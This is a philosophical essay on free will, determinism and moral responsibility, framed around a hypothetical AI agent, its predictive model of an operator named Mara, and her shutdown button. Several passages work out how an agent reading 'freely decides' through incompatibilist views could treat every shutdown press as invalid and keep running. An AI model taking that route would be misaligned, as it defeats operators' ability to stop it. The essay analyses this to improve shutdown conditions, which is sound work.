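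Outside surveys and laboratories, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, used a language model to predict what 20 people would do next on their phones from a month of screenshots. A second language model rated how closely each predicted sequence of actions matched what the person did, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 17% of the predictions scored at least 0.5, as did 26% of those the predicting model was most confident about. These rates are better than they sound, because a phone user has thousands of possible next actions.

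None of these systems is a physical model of a person. Their inputs are words, choices and screenshots, and none of their parts correspond to the person's neurons. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same behavior in different ways, and Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think Centaur leads towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". Brain scanners measure something physical, but Soon's program used the measurements only to guess which of two fingers would move.

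Mara's decision at 17:00 may still be easy to predict, despite these modest scores. In many of the experiments, people choose between options with uncertain payoffs, where even a sensible person may go either way. A colleague who knows Mara's rule and has seen 14 errors in the log would surely do better than 64%. But nobody can predict all her choices, or calculate even one of them from physics.

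### Does the brain fix a single outcome?

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in his book *Determined* (2023) that people have no free will. In *Undetermined* (2025), Mitchell replies that Sapolsky has no good evidence that brains are deterministic. Mitchell says Sapolsky accepts that quantum events are random but thinks they cancel out long before they could affect behavior. If they do, the beliefs, desires and other states in a person's brain at a given moment would allow only one response to whatever happens next.

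Mitchell, who is also a neuroscientist, answers that neurons are noisy, and that decisions could be deterministic only if everything underneath them were. The second claim is too strong. Transistors are noisy too, but engineers design computers to correct for it, so a program can give the same output every time. Mitchell mentions that higher-level constraints could likewise make noisy components produce a fixed result. His better point is that Sapolsky hasn't shown that brains have such constraints. Sapolsky's evidence shows that genes, upbringing and past experience influence behavior, but influences can be strong without settling every choice.

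Mitchell also compares the brain to a court. No country could replace its judges with an algorithm containing all its laws and precedents, because how much each consideration matters depends on the rest of the case. Similarly, a brain can't come with ready-made weights for every situation, so a person has to work out what matters in each one. That seems true, but a deterministic system could do this too. A chess program evaluates positions its programmers never imagined, and it may still give the same score every time it sees the same position. The comparison explains why Mara has to think about an unusual log, but it doesn't show that her thinking could have ended differently.

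The prediction studies can't show whether a brain state allows more than one outcome, because that would require putting the same brain in exactly the same state twice. Park's participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers in two weeks, but their brains had changed as well. If Sapolsky is right, the agent's model could in principle predict with certainty that Mara will press the button. If Mitchell is right, it might only be able to give a probability, such as 97%. In either case, Mitchell would say that Mara makes the decision, because he holds that weighing things up for her own reasons, using her brain, is what it is for her to decide.

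### What people say about a predicted choice

Eddy Nahmias, Jason Shepard and Shane Reuter (2014) tested whether perfect prediction would destroy most people's belief in free will, as some scientists have assumed. In *It's OK if "my brain made me do it"*, they asked students to imagine a future in which a woman called Jill wears a brain-scanning cap for a month. Scientists use her brain activity to predict everything she will do with 100% accuracy, even when she tries to trick them, and they know how she will vote before she does. Nahmias later reported that more than 80% of the participants thought such technology was possible, and that 87% said Jill still had free will. People were much less willing to say she acted freely in another version, where the scientists could alter her choices as well as predict them. The general pattern stayed the same when the story stressed that the mind is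 just the brain, and when mind readers made the predictions instead of scientists.

An earlier story is closer to the agent's model of Mara. In 2005 Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner described a supercomputer that deduces, 20 years before a man named Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. It works from the laws of nature and the state of the world. Jeremy does rob the bank, and 76% of participants said that he acted of his own free will. A wish to blame a robber probably doesn't explain this result, because 79% said the same when the computer predicted that Jeremy would go jogging.

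David Rose, Wesley Buckwalter and Shaun Nichols (2017) doubt that people accept the premise of such stories. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, they report six experiments which suggest that readers bring their own belief in undetermined choices into the story, even where it conflicts with the story. Someone can read that the scanner is never wrong and still imagine that Jill could choose something it didn't predict. If so, that reader's answer that Jill is free isn't evidence of how people judge a perfectly predicted choice, because the reader isn't imagining one. In 2020 the three of them and Nadelhoffer re-examined two classic studies that seemed to show people were compatibilists, and again found that people often read indeterminism into stories that were supposed to be deterministic. Most of Nahmias's participants believed that the technology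 was possible, but they may not have kept its consequences in mind while answering a question about Jill.

This objection weakens the case that people are natural compatibilists, but it doesn't show that they are incompatibilists. Perhaps they would still call Jill free if they fully took in the premise, or perhaps they have never had to decide whether someone so predictable is free. Aaronson expected that reading a reliable record of sealed predictions would radically change Bob's idea of himself. Nahmias's participants, none of whom had ever read such a record, didn't seem to expect this for Jill.

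Surveys are good evidence of what people mean by a word, but even perfect surveys couldn't show whether anyone has free will. Most people could use the term "free will" in a way that fits nothing in the world, as physicists once did with "caloric". A designer who tells an agent to stop when "the operator decides to shut the agent down" is using the ordinary word "decides", so surveys can help show what the instruction means. Nahmias and colleagues mostly asked about freedom and responsibility, but Mara's decision may satisfy the designer's condition without either. A more useful survey for the designer would describe Mara, the log and the agent's forecast, and ask people whether she decided to shut the agent down and, if so, when.

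## Arguments that a determined choice is not free

Incompatibilists have two main arguments that Mara wouldn't press freely in a deterministic world. One is that she has no choice about whether she presses, and the other is that the press doesn't really originate with her.

### The consequence argument

A correct forecast that Mara will press doesn't show that she must press. Necessarily, if the agent has correctly predicted that she will press, she will press, but only this link between the forecast and the press is necessary. Similarly, a correct forecast of rain doesn't make the rain necessary. It is a mistake to infer from the necessary link and the correct forecast that the press itself is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) discusses this mistake as the "fatalist fallacy", and philosophers generally agree that a truth about what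 someone will do doesn't stop her from being able to do something else.

Carl Ginet published an argument for this view in 1966, and Peter van Inwagen has defended versions of it since *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (1975). They argue that if determinism is true, everything people do is a consequence of the laws of nature and the remote past. Nobody has any say over what the laws are or what happened before they were born, so nobody has any say over the consequences, including their own acts.

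In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), van Inwagen made this precise with an operator, N. "N*p*" means that *p* is true and that nobody, now or in the past, has had a choice about it. Writing □*p* for "*p* is logically necessary" and → for "if … then", he gave N two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Under Alpha, nobody has a choice about a logical truth. Under Beta, if nobody has a choice about a fact, nobody has a choice about its consequences either. For example, if nobody has a choice about the sun exploding, or about the fact that life on Earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about life on Earth ending.

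Let H be a complete description of the world at some moment before people existed, L all the laws of nature, and P the fact that Mara presses the button at 17:00.

1. □((H and L) → P), by the definition of determinism.
2. □(H → (L → P)), which is line 1 rearranged.
3. N(H → (L → P)), from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P), from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
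6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So nobody, including Mara, has ever had any choice about whether she presses the button. The same proof works for anything else she does. It doesn't work if the laws leave a real 3% chance that she won't press, because H and L then don't guarantee P and the first line is false.

### A coin that nobody tosses

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta. Suppose Mara has a fair coin in her drawer that nobody ever tosses, though she could have tossed it. The coin doesn't land heads, and she has no choice about that, since she can't make a fair coin land heads. It doesn't land tails, and she has no choice about that either. But she does have a choice about whether both are true, because if she had tossed the coin, one would have been false.

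Alpha and Beta together rule out such a case, where N*p* and N*q* are true but N(*p* and *q*) is false. It is a logical truth that if *p*, then if *q*, then *p* and *q*. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about that truth, and applying Beta twice then takes us from N*p* and N*q* to N(*p* and *q*). Since Alpha looks secure, the fault must lie in Beta, and van Inwagen accepted in 2000 that Beta is invalid.

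He repaired the argument by changing its modal operator. He now calls a truth "untouchable" if nobody is or ever has been able to act in a way such that, if they did, it *might* be false. Mara could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads. The truth that the coin doesn't land heads is therefore not untouchable, and the counterexample fails.

Van Inwagen was less sure of the new Beta than he had been of the old one, but Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, derives it from a standard logic of counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Under the new rule, if *p* and "if *p* then *q*" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then so would *q*. Other philosophers keep the original operator and tighten the rule by requiring that *p* logically entail *q*. They then have to assume that nobody has a choice about the past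 and the laws *taken together*, and the coin example shows why that could be a bigger assumption than it looks.

Hausmann leaves open whether the distant past and the laws of nature are untouchable. Compatibilists who think people can act otherwise in a deterministic world must hold that at least one of them is not.

### What Lewis thought Mara could do

Early compatibilist critics tried to defeat Beta by defining ability so that Mara is able to do something if she would do it if she wanted to. On this definition, she isn't able to change the past or the laws, since wanting to wouldn't help, but she is able to leave the button alone. The argument's premises are then true and its conclusion is false.

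The definition is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism describes Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond-haired dog. Her father offers her a black puppy and a blond one, and she happily picks up the black one. By the definition, she was able to pick up the blond one, because she would have done so if she had wanted to. But she couldn't have wanted to, so it seems wrong to say that she was able to. Some recent compatibilists look instead at whatever in a person underlies the ability, which is faulty in Danielle and intact in Mara.

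David Lewis's 1981 reply doesn't depend on defining ability. Suppose that determinism is true and that Mara presses the button at 17:00. Lewis would say that she was able to leave it alone, and that if she had, the world would have been exactly like ours until shortly before her decision. Then a tiny event that our laws forbid would have happened, perhaps a few extra neurons firing, and everything afterwards would have followed our laws until she took her hand away. Lewis called the tiny event a "miracle". Beebee (2003) explains in *Local Miracle Compatibilism* that it breaks only our laws, since nothing that happens in a world can break that world's own laws.

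Beebee separates two abilities that are easy to confuse:

- A *weak* ability is an ability to do something such that, if you did it, a law would have been broken, though not by your act or anything it caused.
- A *strong* ability is an ability to do something that would itself break a law, or would cause something else to break one.

Throwing a stone faster than light would take a strong ability, and Lewis agreed that nobody has one. Mara needs only the weak kind to leave the button alone, because the miracle comes before her act and helps cause it. Lewis therefore thought the premise about the laws was ambiguous. If it means only that nobody has strong abilities, it's true, but it doesn't follow that Mara had to press. If it means that nobody has weak ones either, the conclusion follows, but the argument gives a compatibilist no reason to accept the premise.

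Other compatibilists hold the laws fixed and say that if Mara had left the button alone, the past would have been different, at least slightly, all the way back to the Big Bang. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a comparison to show that this need not give her power over the past. A man might truthfully say that he would have to be much richer than he is to be dancing on the French Riviera right now, without meaning that going there to dance would make him rich.

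Graham (2017), in *Thinking about Free Will*, gives an example close to Mara's. A woman has a button in front of her and doesn't press it, because she has no desire at all to. She says that of course she could have pressed it, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand, since she would have had no other reason to press it. So she was able to press the button, and if she had pressed it, her recent past would have been slightly different. Nobody would conclude that she can change the past, and the example doesn't assume determinism.

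Graham thinks Lewis's reply is decisive against the consequence argument, though it doesn't prove compatibilism. He notes that van Inwagen would resist the example, since van Inwagen believes that a person with no desire to press a button isn't able to press it, and that people are rarely able to do anything other than what they do.

### The incompatibilist answer

Incompatibilists can accept Lewis's distinction and still find it hard to believe that anyone has the weak ability. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) defends Ginet's slogan that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past". On the determinist's view, the past and the laws already guarantee at 16:00 that Mara will press at 17:00. Lewis has to say that she can refrain, even though she will refrain only if something causally impossible happens first. Van Inwagen used to describe this as an ability to work miracles.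 *Are we free to work miracles?* argues that his definition of a miracle is too broad, and he avoids the word in *Ginet's Principle*, though he still thinks it is fair.

Van Inwagen illustrates the difficulty with a promise. In his example, you believe in both determinism and free will. Next week you have to answer "Yes" or "No" to a question, and for some reason you are convinced that you will say "Yes". Your best friend, whose life depends on the answer, begs you to promise to say "No". You reply that you can't honestly promise, because you will say "No" only if a causally impossible event happens first, and it won't. Your friend points out that, according to your own philosophy, you are still *able* to say "No", and asks why you won't promise. Van Inwagen isn't sure what the best answer is.

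One fairly good answer is that to promise something honestly, you must expect to do it as well as be able to. A man who knows he always has a third martini can't honestly promise to stop at two, even if nothing determines him to have the third. Van Inwagen suggests that compatibilists accept the odd-sounding ability to do what one is determined not to do, and argue that it's harmless. Even a pane of glass that is determined never to break would break if a brick hit it. Van Inwagen describes himself as listing the drawbacks of each view, and doesn't claim to have refuted anyone.

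Beebee, who is no ally of van Inwagen, thinks Lewis can't justify granting people the weak ability to act so that the laws would have been different while denying them the strong ability to do something that would itself break a law. Lewis took the laws to be a kind of summary of everything that happens. If the laws don't constrain what Mara does, it's easy to see how she could have the weak ability, but hard to see why she would lack the strong one. If they do constrain her, it's hard to see how she could have either. In a later paper, *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee denies that acting freely in a deterministic world requires an ability to perform miracles. But she still thinks Lewis's view of laws can't rule out that people have that ability, and proposes to fix this with a broadly conditional account of ability, the kind that incompatibilists tend to reject.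 According to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, Lewis proposed in an outline found after his death in 2001 that someone can do a thing if nothing robustly prevents her from doing it.

So the two sides still disagree about what "able" means, and the agent's model can't settle the disagreement. Both can accept everything it predicts, including that Mara would not have pressed the button if the log had shown 3 errors. That prediction is enough to show that her decision still makes a difference under determinism. Whether the agent receives a stop signal at 17:00 depends on what she decides, which depends on what she reads, even if all of it was settled long ago.

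### Where the press comes from

The other argument isn't about what else Mara could have done. Perhaps she presses because she is cautious, and she is cautious because of something that happened in her last job. If determinism is true, one can follow the causes back past her childhood to a time when she didn't exist. As applied to her, the source argument goes like this:

1. Mara presses freely only if she is the ultimate source of the press, which requires that something necessary for it originates with her.
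2. Nothing originates with her if conditions independent of her were already sufficient for it.
3. If determinism is true, conditions before her birth were sufficient for everything that goes into the press, including her reading the log, weighing what it shows and deciding.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, she isn't the ultimate source of the press, and she doesn't press freely.

The argument would still apply even if Harry Frankfurt was right that people can be responsible for what they do when they had no alternative. Much of its appeal comes from cases of manipulation. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, a woman called Allison walks her dog because somebody has brainwashed her into wanting to. She acts on her own desires, but the walk seems to originate in the brainwashing. If determinism is true, everyone's desires come from causes outside them. Derk Pereboom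 uses a series of four cases to argue that the difference between this and manipulation doesn't matter.

Compatibilists nearly always deny the first premise, and very few deny that determinism would stop people from being ultimate sources. They say that a person can be the source of her actions in every way that matters without being their *first* cause, for example because she acts on desires she endorses or responds to reasons. They also argue that no one could be an ultimate source, even if determinism is false. Something in Mara's brain may then have no sufficient cause, but she seems to have no more control over it than over a roulette wheel in her head.

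Some incompatibilists answer that Mara herself causes her decision, rather than any event in her. When Joe throws a rock through a window, the throw causes the break and Joe's choice causes the throw, but on this view only Joe causes the choice. He isn't an event, so nothing can cause *him* to happen. Many philosophers doubt that this makes sense. A person exists for decades, and it's hard to understand how she could cause something at 17:00 unless some change in her at about that time caused it.

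Robert Kane, a libertarian, tries to do without this special kind of cause. He thinks Mara's reasons cause her choice but don't guarantee it. Suppose the log shows 11 errors, just over her limit, and a hospital is waiting for the agent to finish its work. She is trying both to be careful and not to let the hospital down, and an undetermined process in her brain settles which effort succeeds. Kane would say that either way, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Information Philosopher's *Standard Argument* reports his view that she deserves the credit because of the effort she puts into deciding.

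This describes a choice much better than a roulette wheel does. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't obviously make Mara an ultimate source of her choice, because her reasons also have causes that lead back to events she didn't control.

It is also unclear whether Kane gives Mara control over which way the decision goes. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes a thought experiment in which God returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in before a choice. If Mara has a 60% chance of pressing, she presses in about 600 of the replays. Someone who watched them all would find it hard to believe that the next outcome was up to her and not a matter of chance. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, similarly argues that libertarians can't plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomized outcomes. Kane can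 say that Mara has good reasons whichever way she goes, but those reasons don't explain why she went one way and not the other.

### What "freely decides" would do to the agent

To rule out threats and trickery, a designer might require the agent to stop when the operator *freely* decides to shut it down. The agent's behavior would then depend on its view of free will.

*Hard determinists* are incompatibilists who think determinism is true and therefore that nobody has free will. *Hard incompatibilists*, such as Pereboom, think that people lack the kind of free will that moral responsibility requires whether or not determinism is true, because the sort of chance physics might offer wouldn't provide it. Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson, think free will is impossible for any creature like us. If the agent accepts any of these views and takes "freely" in that sense, the condition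 is never met. Mara could press the button every hour for a week, and the agent would never have to stop. Even if the agent were only 60% confident in hard incompatibilism, it would watch her press the button and think that the condition probably hadn't been met.

An agent that accepted Kane's view would have to look for undetermined events in Mara's brain. A fully predictive model can allow for such events. If the model gives her an exact 60% chance of pressing, both outcomes are possible given the past and the laws, which is all the openness Kane requires. Aaronson disagrees. He thinks that even exact probabilities would rule out her freedom. Kane also differs from many traditional libertarians, who seem to need a world in which the laws don't fully cover human choices. If they are right, an agent that built a fully predictive model of Mara would have good evidence that she isn't free.

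Kane's reading would have odd results in practice. Mara is torn when the log shows 11 errors, but not when it shows 14, so the clearer the case for shutdown, the less likely it is that anything in her brain remains undetermined. Kane does allow a decision to be free if it comes from a character she formed through earlier undetermined choices. But the agent would need to know which of her choices, perhaps 20 years ago, were undetermined, and a model of the office this afternoon might not contain that information. Van Inwagen's view is at least as awkward. If Mara has no desire to leave the agent running, he would say that she can't refrain from pressing the button. If the agent counted a decision as free only when the operator could have decided otherwise, it would ignore the operator who was surest that it should stop.

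Beebee describes the libertarian's view of the actual world as "something of a hostage to scientific fortune". If some of the laws relevant to action are deterministic and others aren't, whether someone could have done otherwise may depend on subtle facts that only a "fantastically knowledgeable scientist" could discover. The agent might have that knowledge through its model of Mara, but nobody in the office could check its answer. Beebee adds that in a sufficiently indeterministic world, even a person acting under threat might be able to do otherwise, because the threat would have a tiny chance of failing. If the agent looked only for this kind of openness, it might count a press at gunpoint as free and a calm one as unfree, the opposite of what the designer wanted.

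Most of these problems disappear if the condition says only "decides", because few incompatibilists deny that people make decisions. The source argument is about whether Mara is the ultimate source of her choices, which presupposes that she makes some. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that Allison might still choose to walk her dog because of her beliefs and desires in a deterministic world. Van Inwagen defines free will as being able to take either of two courses of action when trying to decide between them. Someone who thinks Mara can take only one can still agree that she is trying to decide and that she eventually does.

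### Should it depend on physics?

John Martin Fischer thinks our view of ourselves as responsible people should be *resilient*, meaning that it shouldn't depend on what physicists discover about determinism. If he woke up to a newspaper headline announcing that determinism is true, he wouldn't stop regarding his family and friends as responsible for what they do, and he doesn't think he should. It would be strange if their moral standing depended on whether the equations that describe their behavior give probabilities of 100% or 99%.

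Fischer accepts that determinism may rule out *regulative control*, which includes the power to bring about a different outcome. He thinks responsibility requires only *guidance control*, which a person has when an act comes from her own reasons-responsive process, and which determinism does not rule out. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) rejects this division and argues that a person is responsible for what she has done only if, on at least one occasion, she was able to act otherwise. If he is right, anything that shows people never have that ability also threatens responsibility.

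The best incompatibilist reply to the resilience argument is that a belief's importance is no evidence that it's true. Some discoveries should shake our view of ourselves, even on Fischer's account. If neuroscientists found that weighing reasons never affected what people do, and that people made up their reasons afterwards, he would have to conclude that nobody had guidance control. He can answer that this discovery would be about something that matters to responsibility, whereas the difference between 99% and 100% doesn't matter to it. That seems plausible, but incompatibilists deny it on the basis of the consequence and source arguments. The headline makes their conclusion look incredible, but it doesn't show a mistake in either argument.

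Van Inwagen wrote in 1983 that if science proved determinism, he would conclude that his own argument for incompatibilism contained an error, because he was surer that people have free will than he was of the argument's premises. Fischer finds it odd for a philosopher to plan to change his mind about a point of logic because of a discovery in physics.

Resilience is more persuasive as advice to a designer than as an argument about responsibility. Philosophers can't make people responsible by choosing a convenient definition, but the designer can choose what the agent should respond to. If the condition for stopping requires Mara's decision to be free, a convincing paper on quantum mechanics or the metaphysics of laws could change whether the agent stops when she presses the button. If it requires only that she decide, the agent still has to stop even after reading that determinism is true.

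## Acting on endorsed desires and responding to reasons

A condition that omits "freely" still leaves open what makes a press Mara's own. She might press because she has judged the log, because she has panicked, or because she can't stop herself, and the button closes the same circuit each time. Compatibilists need a way to tell these cases apart that doesn't depend on whether she could have done otherwise. Some ask whether she endorses the desire she acts on, and others ask whether she would have acted differently if her reasons had been different.

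### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A desire to do something, such as eat cheesecake, is a *first-order* desire. A desire about a desire, such as wanting to want to exercise, is a *second-order* desire. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that actually moves a person to act her *will*. If she wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her, she has a *second-order volition*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats his example of a second-order desire that is not a volition, in which a psychotherapist wants to feel a craving for narcotics to understand a patient better, but has no wish to take any.

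Frankfurt then compares two drug addicts. Each has an irresistible desire to take the drug and also a desire not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on her desire to abstain, but she takes the drug anyway. The willing addict wants to act on her craving, and she does. Frankfurt holds that a person acts of her own free will if and only if she acts on the desire she wants to act on. The willing addict therefore takes the drug freely, although she couldn't have refrained. Anyone who knows about their addictions could predict that both will take the drug, but on his view this doesn't affect whether either acts freely.

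Suppose Mara reads the 14 errors, panics, and hits the button to make the fear stop. She has always disliked acting out of fear, and she wants bad logs to be her reason for shutting agents down. On Frankfurt's account, she doesn't press of her own free will, even though her own rule calls for a press. A Pomona College course page quotes his remark on this kind of luck, that a person may lack free will even when her will matches her second-order volition, if she knows that the match is "not [her] own doing but only a happy chance".

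Calm presses can also fail Frankfurt's test. He calls a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*, because it doesn't care which of its desires move it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* extends the idea to single acts, so that a person acts wantonly if the desire she acts on doesn't result from a second-order volition. Many routine acts are probably like this. At the end of a long shift, Mara may see 14 errors and press the button with no opinion about her motives. If the shutdown condition required endorsement, the agent could ignore her.

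The standard objection, which Gary Watson raised in 1975, is that second-order desires are only more desires, and a person can feel alienated from them too. Mara's wish not to act from fear might come from an old boss who sneered at nervous people, and she might be sick of caring what he thought. Then it isn't obvious why the wish is more truly her own than the fear. A third-order desire wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because she could disown that as well, and so on without end.

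Frankfurt revised his account twice in reply. In 1987 he proposed that a person identifies with a desire if her higher-order volition in favor of it is unopposed and she judges that further deliberation wouldn't change her mind. But an addict who has given up the struggle could meet both conditions. In 1994 he added that the person must take an active part in shaping her will and not just find herself resigned to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement may protect his account from the regress. It also makes the account harder to apply. The agent could run its model forward to see whether another hour's thought would change Mara's mind, but it would need a theory of what counts as taking an active part before it could check for that.

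### Valuing and wanting

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) replaces the hierarchy of desires with two sources of motivation. People want some things because they judge them good, and want other things regardless of whether they judge them good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racket without seeing anything good about it. Desires for the same thing can also have different sources. Someone might want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because she enjoys eating. Fear gives people inclinations that arise independently of their judgment, and Watson says that creatures with such passions can be moved "in spite of themselves".

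On his account, a person acts unfreely when her own motivation keeps her from getting what she most values. He thinks the ordinary difference between free and unfree acts has "nothing at all to do with the truth or falsity of determinism", though he doesn't present this as a defense of compatibilism.

This fits Mara's panic well, but only if the log shows few errors. If she panics over six errors, she shuts down an agent that she thinks should keep running, so her fear has kept her from what she values. If she panics over 14, the same fear makes her press, but she gets what she values, so Watson's definition doesn't clearly make that press unfree. Finding a fault in it requires asking what the fear would have made her do if the log had been different.

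J. David Velleman raised another difficulty in 1992 by asking why a person's value judgments should represent her any more than her second-order desires do. Mara might have picked up her values from that boss too. Michael Bratman answers that the policies she has committed herself to represent her, because they connect her activities over time in the way that makes her the same person from one day to the next. Mara has such a policy, the limit she set herself at 09:00, and it explains why she opens the log at all. Bratman could say that a press that carries out this policy is hers, while the panicked press only happens to agree with it. But again, that difference would show up only in logs she didn't read.

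### Five logs

Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) build their account of guidance control on these other cases. They require the act to come from the person's own moderately reasons-responsive *mechanism*, meaning the process that actually leads to it. Cyr, in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, spells out the conditions:

- The process must be *receptive* to reasons. Across a range of possible situations it recognizes reasons for and against the act in an understandable pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons.
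- It must be at least weakly *reactive* to reasons. In at least one possible situation where it recognizes a sufficient reason to do something else, the person does that other thing.
- It must be the person's *own*. She must see herself as having an effect on the world, accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for what she does, and base this view of herself on appropriate evidence.

The possible situations have the same laws of nature as the actual one, so none of them requires a miracle. Fischer and Ravizza look at the process rather than the whole person because something outside the process, such as a locked door, might stop her from acting differently without influencing what she actually does.

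Suppose three different processes could lead Mara from reading the log to pressing the button. The table shows how she would respond to five possible error counts under each process.

| Errors in the log | Responsive process | Compulsive process | Erratic process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | leaves the button | presses | presses |
| 9 | leaves the button | presses | leaves the button |
| 11 | presses | presses | leaves the button |
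| 14 (the actual log) | presses | presses | presses |
| 50 | presses | presses | leaves the button |

All three produce a press at 14 errors, so nobody could tell which one was operating by watching what happens at 17:00. The compulsive process might still be receptive to reasons. If Mara saw three errors, she might say the agent is working perfectly well and press anyway. She would then recognize the reason not to press without reacting to it.

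The erratic process does react, since Mara sometimes leaves the button alone, but not in any sensible pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case about Matilda, who is having a wonderful time at a dance. She wouldn't stop waltzing for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 and not for $1,001, something would be wrong with her. Fischer and Ravizza don't require a response to every good reason, because then nobody who knowingly did wrong would have guidance control. Matilda could keep waltzing after hearing that her mother has been badly hurt, knowing that she ought to stop, and still act from a moderately responsive process.

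Five error counts test only one sort of reason. A box with a counter and a spring could reproduce the responsive column exactly, even though it has no guidance control over anything. A proper test of Mara would add other cases, such as a colleague phoning to say that the log came from a test machine, or a hospital relying on the agent for the next hour.

### Filling in the table

With a fully predictive model of Mara, the agent can fill in every row of this table. For the top row, it sets the log in its model to three errors, leaves the rest of the office as it was, and runs the model forward to see what she does. Setting a variable by replacing its usual causes is called an *intervention*, written here as do(log = 3). Searching the records for days when the log showed three errors can give a different answer, because those days might have been mostly Sundays, when a more nervous colleague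 was on duty.

On this account, prediction provides a test of Mara's control and doesn't threaten it. The single forecast that she will press at 14 errors doesn't show whether she is judging the log or acting from compulsion, but the forecasts for the other four logs do, and a better model makes that test more reliable. Her colleagues, by contrast, can only guess what she would do with a log that has never come up.

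Exact probabilities work just as well for testing whether the operator responds to reasons. If the chance that she presses is 1% when the log shows three errors and 97% when it shows 14, she responds to the log. If the chance is 97% in both cases, she doesn't. Intermediate figures would fit the view that responsiveness comes in degrees. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* describes someone who meets the conditions for guidance control but doesn't seem morally responsible, and considers whether Coates and Swenson's graded version of the view can handle the case.

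The table omits the third condition, ownership. Suppose Mara finds out about the agent's model and concludes that she is a cog and can't fairly be blamed for what she presses. Her responses to all five logs might stay the same, yet on Fischer and Ravizza's account she would lose guidance control. Andrew Eshleman objects that a person's refusal to see herself as responsible is often part of what she is guilty of. The objection seems right here, since Mara shouldn't escape responsibility for a careless shutdown by coming to believe that she is a cog.

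### Control without an alternative

When a fuse was about to blow at 17:00, Mara had no regulative control over whether the agent stopped, but she could still have guidance control over her press, because it came from her own reading of the log. The table doesn't establish that she had regulative control over the press either, since an incompatibilist can accept every row and still hold that with *this* log she could only press.

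Philosophers call Fischer's view, that determinism would leave responsibility intact even if it removed regulative control, *semicompatibilism*. John Maier argued in 2015 that this position is unstable. He analyzes abilities, skills and other powers in terms of a person's *options*, the things she can choose among in a given situation. If determinism takes away her options, he thinks, it must also take away these powers. Cyr replies that "option" is ambiguous and that neither meaning threatens semicompatibilism. The table also suggests a simple reply. Even if pressing the button is Mara's only option at 14 errors, she leaves it alone at three, so leaving it alone must be an option for her there.

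Susan Wolf thinks responsibility requires an alternative only when a person acts badly. Someone who sees what is right and can't help doing it would be no freer if she could also act irrationally. But it would be unreasonable to blame a person who couldn't have done what reason required. On Wolf's view, Mara can deserve credit for shutting down a dangerous agent even if she couldn't have left it on, but she can deserve blame for leaving it on only if she could have shut it down.

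That second case is also a problem for Fischer and Ravizza. Suppose Mara sees the 14 errors, knows she should press, and goes home because she has tickets for a concert. They can blame her if she would have pressed at 50 errors, since this shows that the process behind her decision reacts to reasons. But as Michael McKenna and Paul Russell point out, if determinism is true, she wouldn't have reacted to the reason they blame her for ignoring. Every time the model is run with 14 errors, it predicts that she goes to the concert. Fischer and Ravizza reply in effect that a general capacity to react is enough, because a process that reacts to one reason could react to any. Whether this is plausible depends on what counts as the same process.

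### Which process was it?

Suppose the compulsive Mara would not press the button if it were on fire. She would then react to one sufficient reason, which is all that weak reactivity requires. Fischer and Ravizza discuss a similar case, in which Brown is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu and would resist it only for an exceptionally strong reason. They say that such a reason would give him more energy or focus, so he would be acting from a different mechanism. McKenna objects that they have no basis for saying this. One could equally say that Brown has a single mechanism that reacts only to very strong reasons. Fischer and Ravizza rely on intuitions about examples and give no general rule for counting mechanisms.

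Whether Mara's panic counts as responsive or compulsive depends on which mechanism is chosen. Suppose she panicked only because the log was so bad, and would have read a log with three errors calmly and left the button alone. If the mechanism is everything in her head that leads from the log to her hand, changing the log to three errors also removes the panic, and her responses match the responsive column. If the mechanism is the panic itself, she has to stay frightened when the log changes. She then presses at three errors too, and her responses match the compulsive column. The agent can calculate both sets of responses, but its physics doesn't determine which set to use. A more detailed model makes the choice harder because it offers many more candidates. At one extreme is her whole brain, which would make nearly everything she does come from the same mechanism. At the other is the exact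 state of every neuron as she reads, which couldn't stay the same if the log were any different.

Ishtiyaque Haji proposes holding fixed the person's evaluative scheme and the desire that moves her. He counts a desire as the same only if everything that contributes to its strength is the same. A severe addict's desire gets so much of its strength from the drug that it belongs to a different sort of mechanism from an ordinary person's. Mara's desire to press gets its strength from fear when she is panicked and from her opinion of the log when she is calm. Under Haji's rule, the agent would therefore keep her frightened when it fills in the table, which seems right.

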